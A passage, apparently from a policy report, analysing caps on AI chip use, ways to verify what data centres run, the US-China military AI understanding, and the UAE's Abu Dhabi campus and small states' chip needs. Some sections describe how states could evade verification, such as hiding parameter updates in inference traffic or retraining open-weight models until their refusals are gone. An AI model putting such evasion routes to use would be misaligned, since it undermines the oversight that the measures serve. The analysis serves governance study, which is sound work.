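The plan does nothing comparable for hacking or economic advantage. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company with a million H100s could increase the number of chips serving customers from 190,000 to 510,000. That would be enough to run about 2.5 million long-context copies of the small model used in earlier sections, up from just under a million. The attack on Hugging Face needed at most 5,600 chips, about 1% of the 510,000. If the customers are software firms and banks, their work could add to the country's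 economic lead while the company stayed well within the cap.

The company would watch for misuse, and in the example its classifiers grow from 4% of computing to 11%, roughly in step with its customers. But this safeguard is the company's own, and the plan doesn't limit what customers may do. Those customers could include a state agency with a contract.

Related proposals also steer chips towards inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option to require companies to use all their computing for inference during a pause. IFP, an American think tank, would wait until automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, then reward companies for measures such as moving resources into inference and new applications. These proposals are meant to keep AI from improving too fast, and chips that are serving customers aren't being used to improve the next model. But someone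 worried about a state running ten million copies of a model would see this shift to inference as part of the problem.

### From companies to states

Dean and Larsen's method assumes a company that has customers with accounts and answers to a government. A state that runs an open-weight model in its own data centres has no such customers and no government above it. If the United States and China each agreed to use no more than 20% of their computing for capabilities research, either country's hacking agents and military planners would count as internal inference with little effect on capabilities, which the cap doesn't limit. With a million H100s, 20% of them used for capabilities research and 7% idle, a state could use the other 730,000 for such work and run about 3.6 million long-context copies of the example model.

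The penalties would also have to change. A company's directors might fear the penalties for a false financial statement, but a government that submits a false report faces only what other governments are prepared to do, such as cutting off its chip supply or leaving the agreement.

Secrecy is a harder problem. An auditor needs to see code, and in doubtful cases transcripts, to tell research from other work. No army will show a rival the transcripts of its planning agents, so a state would demand an exemption, much like the zero-data-retention agreements that commercial customers have. If the exemption covered 10% of a million H100s, the state could hide 100,000 chips' worth of capabilities research, 1.5 times what the cap allows.

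An equal percentage would favour whichever state has more chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in AI computing at nine to one, less than the fourteen to one implied by Epoch AI's older count. Parrack argues that the United States can safely slow its research because its strength lies more in this lead than in having models a few months ahead, and because the chips could run AI workers across the economy and, if needed, the military. This argument may reassure Washington, but Beijing would see in it the American advantage it was agreeing to accept. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate, which would narrow the gap in research but not in the number of copies of AI models each country could run.

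The two states could instead each limit capabilities research to the same absolute amount of computing power, such as 200,000 H100s' worth. China would prefer this. The United States would have to give up its lead in capabilities research, but not its lead in other uses of chips.

### Checking what chips are doing

An inspector checking a rule on how chips are used must confirm that the declared work is what the state says it is, and that there is no undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes compute accounting, a method for doing most of this. Each data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the owner then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

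A cap on use needs much less precise accounting than a ban on large training runs, provided the inspectors can classify what they see. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s deliver 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit for a training run, in about seven hours, or 1% of a month. A state with that many chips could account for 99% of its chip-hours for the month and still have had time for one run at the limit. If capabilities research were capped at 20% of chip-hours, the same missing 1% would raise it to 21% at most.

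Inspectors could verify a job by rerunning part of it and comparing the results, which shows whether the declared code and data produced the declared output. They would need to do this in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart say that would be hard to arrange, because one side fears leaks and the other fears tampering.

MIRI has published a design that tries to avoid this. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping the network cables of the inspected servers and rerunning some of the recorded work in a closed environment, which releases only a report in an agreed format. Neither side has to trust any digital part of the system, because repeated recomputation, cross-checks and physical monitoring would expose a part that misbehaved. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could replace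 the recomputation if cryptographers make them practical for this purpose.

Inspectors can also measure electricity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that compares the current a chip draws with a reference recording of the declared work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording in which the chip was doing prohibited training. But if someone had corrupted the reference, the check could fail undetected. Under a treaty, the inspected state might supply the reference, or at least the machine it comes from. Scher and Thiergart had expected such measurements to be hard to rely on against a state, but feasible if inspectors got temporary access to the code.

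An electrical measurement can distinguish training from inference, but it is much less likely to distinguish one kind of inference from another. A copy that answers customers and a copy that attacks a bank may be the same model writing tokens at the same speed. Rerunning the job would show the prompts, but these may not reveal its purpose, because an agent that looks for weaknesses in a network does similar work whether its owner wants to repair the network or break into it. AI research is easier to check for because it eventually needs experiments that train something, and these leave traces in the log and in the electrical current.

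Sources differ on how soon these tools could be used. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. According to an article in Lawfare, others could also apply confidential computing, in which a chip runs approved code on data that outsiders can't read, at scale today. OpenMined, a software organisation, has tried it with AISI and Anthropic. But Anthropic took part willingly, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-funded state. They think most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. One that they find promising, a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip that compares the chip's memory with the declared job, could take less than two years to design and test.

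*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) is an overview by a self-described non-expert. It explains that a pause on training signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. A use cap depends on these tools even more than a pause does, because it assumes that the data centres stay open.

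### Slow links that permit inference

Inspectors could skip some of this by making certain work physically difficult. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text that copies of a model read and write, but not gradients, the corrections to the parameters that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't need to see the owner's code.

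With the example model, 128 H100s can run 12,800 short-context copies, which together write 640,000 tokens a second, or about 2.6 megabytes a second at four bytes a token. Suppose the link allows only that much traffic. To train the same model across three such groups, each group would have to exchange about 20 GB of gradients (two bytes for each of 10 billion parameters) at every step, which would take more than two hours. A run of 17 trillion tokens, at 10 million tokens a step, has 1.7 million steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 400 years. Methods that need a hundredth of the traffic would cut this to four years. One group could also train the model without using the link, which would take seven and a half months for 10^24 FLOP.

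Scher and Thiergart designed their checks around pretraining, and noted that later agreements might have to cover inference or post-training. Reinforcement learning is one reason they might, because it consists largely of inference, which the slow link does not prevent. One group of chips could generate attempts at tasks all day and send them as ordinary text to a second group, which would train on them. Once a day, the second group would send back the new parameters, a 10 GB transfer that takes 65 minutes. If training changes only a small add-on to the model, a hundredth of its size, the transfer takes 40 seconds.

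The second group would need about 96 of its 128 chips to train on everything the first wrote, so the pair could continue indefinitely without breaking the limit on either link. If the writing groups sent on only the best tenth of their attempts, one training group could train on what ten writing groups sent.

Inspectors could set a lower limit for incoming traffic, since prompts are usually short and nobody serving customers needs to load new parameters every day. But agents that watch video or a computer screen take in far more data than agents that read text, and an owner could hide new parameters in that stream. The log in Dean and Larsen's plan would deal with this case better than the cables do, but only if its entries are true. Attempts written for reinforcement learning count as capabilities work, and each entry for customer inference records whether the text feeds into training.

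### Cloud providers and Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Cloud providers could do some of the checking when users rent chips. Ansari describes proposals that would have providers verify who their customers are, as banks do, keep records, and cut off those who break the rules. These checks are simpler for training, where a few identifiable customers book many chips for weeks. Inference arrives as a stream of small requests, many of them sent by software, and one customer can spread them over many accounts. Reading the requests also intrudes more on people's privacy than recording that a company rented a cluster.

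These checks don't cover a state that owns its chips. They are also weak for the leading AI companies, because several run their own data centres or are tied to a single cloud company.

Ansari's survey compares twenty ways of governing inference, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. It rates each on a four-point scale, from technology already in commercial use to ideas that exist only in academic papers. Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses. The rating covers only whether the underlying technology exists, so a high rating doesn't mean a method is ready to be used for governance. For example, a company may log requests so that it can bill accurately, without keeping records that would convince a suspicious government.

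Ansari also rated the mechanisms against opponents who might be the model's developer, the organisation running it, a user, or someone who modifies it. None rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Such a state can lie about which model it is running or interfere with the software meant to identify it. Fine-tuning also removes any restriction built into the model. This weakens another of Scher and Thiergart's ideas, designing AI systems that refuse to help break international agreements, because a state could retrain an open-weight model until it helped.

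The ratings depend partly on judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Such differences probably don't affect the finding about states, because it follows from who controls the machines. But the finding applies to mechanisms that Ansari assessed mainly by what commercial providers offer. Foreign inspectors in the building, with their own meters and cameras, are a different kind of check, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

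### The US-China understanding on military AI

The United States and China have already agreed on one very general rule about AI use. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The account comes from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who described the agreement on television on 20 November. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

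A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. That leaves open which military actions count as major, how closely a person has to be involved, and how either government would know that the other was complying. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower version for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

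The understanding does not limit how many copies of a model an army may run. The 2025 espionage campaign would probably have complied with it, even if the campaign had counted as a major military action, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At the earlier estimate of 20 to 30 intrusions per operator, a thousand officers could supervise 20,000 to 30,000 intrusions at once, with a human involved in every one.

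Even this much would be harder to verify than the share of chips that do AI research. A log could record that an officer pressed a button before each strike, but a government could write such a log afterwards, and even a genuine log would not show whether the officer had time to think. The rule also matters most during a war, when neither side is likely to let the other's inspectors near its command systems. Both governments could agree to it quickly because they kept all their chips and gave no one the right to inspect them.

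## States that want to run models: the United Arab Emirates data-centre campus

Most states want enough computing power to run AI models for their ministries, companies and citizens, and are not trying to train the world's best model. An agreement on AI would affect how they get that computing power, and few have a large stock of chips to bargain with. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), with about 11 million people, has gone further than almost any other small state in securing computing power.

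### The campus and its chips

On 15 May 2025, during a visit by Donald Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. The Emirati AI company G42 would build it and several American companies would help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At the earlier figure of 10,000 H100s per 10 megawatts, 5 gigawatts could run five million H100s, more than four times the number of chips that Epoch AI attributed to China. The campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

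The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In late October 2026 G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start running before the end of the year but had not given an exact date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

US approval of the chips took longer than the announcement of the campus. In November 2025 Washington cleared the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, or the equivalent, according to ServerNews' Russian trade report *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). If a GB300 is counted as one chip a little over twice as fast as an H100, each country's allowance is about 80,000 H100-equivalents. In January 2026 G42 was still waiting for its first chips. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the licence requirement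 for a list of approved buyers. The number of chips delivered so far is unclear, because the rule sets no limit on how many these buyers may import and G42 has described its first stage in megawatts.

Iranian attacks have also changed the plan. In March 2026 they damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed people, the first phase will go ahead with extra protection, but the rest will probably be spread across the country. Officials are considering building some of it underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

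### Who may use the chips

In the 2025 announcement, the two governments reserved the campus's computing for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, and promised stricter checks on their customers. Reuters reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

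That split is about who controls the chips. Local users could still get much more than a fifth of the output. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. But G42 also wants to sell AI services abroad, and neither government has promised residents a fixed share.

In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. When the United States relaxed its controls in July 2026, the UAE reaffirmed that it would match its investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

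The July rule lets these buyers import AI chips without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

| Buyer | Condition |
|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or successfully reapply |
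| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Covers their subsidiaries |

In 2025 the UAE was mainly to host chips for American companies, but its armed forces can now buy their own, although American restrictions on particular end uses and end users still apply. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, notes that the Bureau also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, a state-backed fund that had used a digital currency linked to Trump's family for a $2 billion investment.

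### Owning, hosting or buying access

A state can own chips, host chips that foreigners operate or inspect, or buy access to models that run abroad. The UAE does at least the first two. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Aleria, a local company, is building up its own stock of chips, although its expansion includes a data centre in the United States. Stargate UAE is the main example of hosting. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also signed agreements with the Abu Dhabi government on public-sector uses of AI. A government without a campus could sign a similar contract and use models that run abroad.

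| | Owning chips | Hosting chips that others operate | Buying access to models abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the state | High at the start | Land, power and whatever the deal demands | Pays only for what it uses |
| Secrecy of its own use | High, unless inspectors come in | Depends on the operator's logs and contract | Low, because the provider can read or record requests |
| How quickly foreigners can cut it off | Over years, as chips wear out | At once, though the chips stay in the country | At once |
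| Open-weight models | Any that fit on the chips | Those the operator agrees to run | Those the provider offers |

A provider can cut off a customer that buys access. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry after press reports about surveillance of Palestinians. It could not have done the same to chips the unit owned. An owner still depends on foreign suppliers for spare parts and replacements, but if they stop supplying it, it has some years to find others.

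A host state is in an intermediate position, because the foreign operator can switch off the service but the host's police can enter the building. If the host seized the chips and got them running without the operator's software keys, it could load an open-weight model and become an owner. An exporting state worried about this might insist on chips with built-in locks, which would also make owners easier to cut off.

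The table leaves out an advantage of foreign computing for states in dangerous places, which is that models run abroad can be safe from attacks at home. Amazon's cloud services in the Gulf were still disrupted six months after the March attacks. Missiles can hit a state's own chips there just as easily as Amazon's, but they could not have reached a model running in Oregon.

### Chips for ten million people

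How many chips does a small country need? Suppose it has ten million people, of whom five million work. In the table's first row, five million people each use a chatbot every day and receive 10,000 tokens of answers, or ten long replies. Together that is 5 × 10^10 tokens a day, or about 580,000 a second. If demand at the busiest time is three times the average and each chip produces 1,070 tokens a second, the rate DeepSeek measured in 2025, the country needs:

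580,000 × 3 ÷ 1,070 ≈ 1,600 chips

The other rows use the small example model with contexts of 100,000 tokens, and one H100 can run five copies of the model at that length. They assume that each chip uses one kilowatt and costs $31,000, the price in the MIRI draft.

| Use | H100s | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for five million people a day | 1,600 | 1.6 MW | $50 million |
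| 50,000 agents for the government | 10,000 | 10 MW | $310 million |
| An agent for one worker in ten | 100,000 | 100 MW | $3.1 billion |
| An agent for every worker | 1,000,000 | 1 GW | $31 billion |

A larger model could need several times as many chips, while a newer chip could replace several H100s. These corrections hardly matter because the estimates range so widely, from a chatbot for everybody, which takes about as much computing as a mid-sized company might buy, to an agent for every worker, which would take all of Stargate UAE. The Emirati government wants agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, so its initial needs are somewhere around the second row of the table.

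For the chatbot, buying access would cost about as much as owning. The chips cost $10 million a year when spread over five years, before power, buildings and staff. Buying the same 18 trillion tokens a year would cost $18 million at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. So a small state that doesn't mind a foreign company seeing its citizens' questions has little financial reason to build anything. The main reasons to own chips are secrecy, the risk of being cut off, and the much larger computing needs of agents.

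### Where the chips are

Few countries could supply even the amount in the second row from data centres at home. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins surveyed where the largest cloud companies offer AI chips. They sorted countries into three groups: a "Compute North" that hosts chips suited to training, a "Compute South" whose chips are better suited to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud AI chips. The survey predates the Gulf deals, leaves out clusters that governments or companies keep for themselves, and records which types of chip each place offered but not how many.

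States in the Compute South host the kind of computing capacity that a cap on training runs does not restrict, while states in the Compute Desert have to buy access from abroad or start importing chips.

The newest American deals concentrate chips in a few rich or closely allied states. On 23 November 2026 the United States approved a sale to Qatar worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The sale covers 300,000 advanced chips, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centres in Qatar, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). A week later Nvidia announced that its partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. The sale would give Qatar, which has about three million people, roughly 100 chips per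 thousand residents. The United States would have 46 per thousand even if it had all 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI traced to named companies.

### What each cap would do to a small state

A run cap does little harm to a state that never planned to train frontier models. It may even help, because if nobody can train above the cap, new open-weight models will stay closer to the best new models anywhere. The UAE would lose some ability to train its own models, however. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Training it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, nearly four times the limit in MIRI's draft. Under that limit the institute could still fine-tune other people's models, but it couldn't train another Falcon of that size from scratch.

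Capping chip holdings at today's levels would do far more harm. A country with 1,600 H100s could give its people a chatbot but could run only 8,000 long-context agents. Better algorithms would raise that number, but not the country's share of the world's computing power. The cap would also give states a reason to buy as many chips as possible before it took effect.

The parties could set the cap by population instead. Dividing the world's 20.2 million chips equally per person would give a country of ten million about 25,000, enough to run the chatbot and some 117,000 agents. The United States would almost certainly refuse, because it would have to give up most of its chips.

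The United States has already tried to limit other countries' chips by quota. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted a rule that would have limited most countries, including the UAE, to importing the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with more for approved companies. The rule put no limit on chips in the United States. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before unveiling the Abu Dhabi campus.

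How any cap on chip holdings affects a host country also depends on whether inspectors count chips by location or by owner. If they count by location, Qatar would have 300,000 chips under the new deal, and the American companies there could use up two-thirds of its allowance. If they count by owner, Qatar might have only 100,000, but the American companies' chips would count against the American limit, and the US government might tell the companies to bring them home.

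A speed cap would mainly affect how a state arranged its chips. Under the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s per site in Miotti's plan, five million H100s would have to be split among about 500 data centres. The UAE may already be moving away from a single campus for fear of missiles, though probably to far fewer than 500 sites. Data centres inside mountains would also be harder for foreign satellites to find.

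A use cap leaves such a state nearly all its capacity. If it spends 2% of its computing on making AI more capable, a 20% limit doesn't constrain it, and it can use the rest for agents. But it would have to give inspectors enough access to rule out hidden research. The foreign operator of a hosted cluster could supply many of the records they need. A defence ministry that had bought its own chips to keep foreigners from reading its prompts would probably find inspection harder to accept than a smaller stock of chips.

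### What joining states would get

Agreements that restrict chips usually offer something in exchange. In a post on countries outside MIRI's proposed agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and help with costs. Members would refuse to sell chips to outsiders and could ban imports of AI services from them.

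For a state with no chips, supervised computing could be a good offer. But the post doesn't specify how much computing would be available, and the coalition would decide which uses count as socially beneficial. It would presumably accept a tax office or a hospital, but probably not a military planner. A state that wants AI for its army would have to use its own declared chips, with inspectors present.

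*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import advanced chips only if a new International AI Agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would begin with a registry that gave every advanced chip a unique identity, and later add random audits and security features on the chips. Belfield argues that suppliers could enforce the agreement because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods have 6 to 59 manufacturers each.

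Certification would let a state buy chips, but it wouldn't guarantee that the state could afford them. Belfield's certification also depends on how a state regulates frontier training. Unless the agency added rules on inference, a rich certified state could import as many chips as it liked and run permitted models on all of them.

At the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026, Xi Jinping proposed a China-led open-source AI network for developing economies, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). Open-weight models are useless without chips to run them, so the network would help countries in the Compute Desert only if China also sold them chips or ran the models for them, and China is short of advanced chips itself. Huawei has tried to sell its processors to the UAE, ServerNews reports, but the Emirati deal with Washington shows that accepting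 American chips can mean giving up Chinese technology.

American partners can also use open-weight models. G42 joined an alliance for open AI that Nvidia started, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

### If the access is withdrawn

A small state might join the agreement, accept inspectors and stop buying its own chips, then find a few years later that the larger powers no longer kept their commitments. The UAE has some reason to worry about this. American policy on chip sales to the UAE went from a quota to individual licences to free access for approved buyers in about 18 months. G42's approval has an expiry date, and a later administration could change the rule again.

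A state that left MIRI's agreement would not regain its independence, because it must help neutralise its large chip clusters during the 12 months before its exit takes effect. The rule is aimed at states that might race for superintelligence, but a state with a genuine complaint about broken promises would also lose its clusters.

The agreement could guarantee each member a fixed quota of chips or chip-hours that no single government could suspend. Basic services would need only a small share of the world's chips. Providing the chatbot in the example to all 8.2 billion people would take about 1.3 million H100s, or 7% of Epoch AI's world count. On the same assumptions, an agent for every worker would take 820 million H100s, 41 times the count, so no agreement could promise that today. The quota would also have to grow as countries found more uses for AI, or it would end up limiting them as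 a cap would.

A physical reserve could back such a promise, as one already does for nuclear fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a store of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails for political reasons. An AI equivalent could be a few data centres in neutral countries, with open-weight models already loaded. Unlike uranium, chips lose much of their value within a few years even when unused, so members would have to keep paying to replace them.

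Joint control would also protect a state's access. The chips would be on its soil and run on the kind of shared permits that Aguirre suggests. If the United States, China and the host each held a key and any two could issue a permit, neither Washington nor Beijing could shut the data centre down alone. Together they still could, for example if they caught the host doing banned research. The weakness is that the host and one friendly power could keep the chips running over the other's objections.
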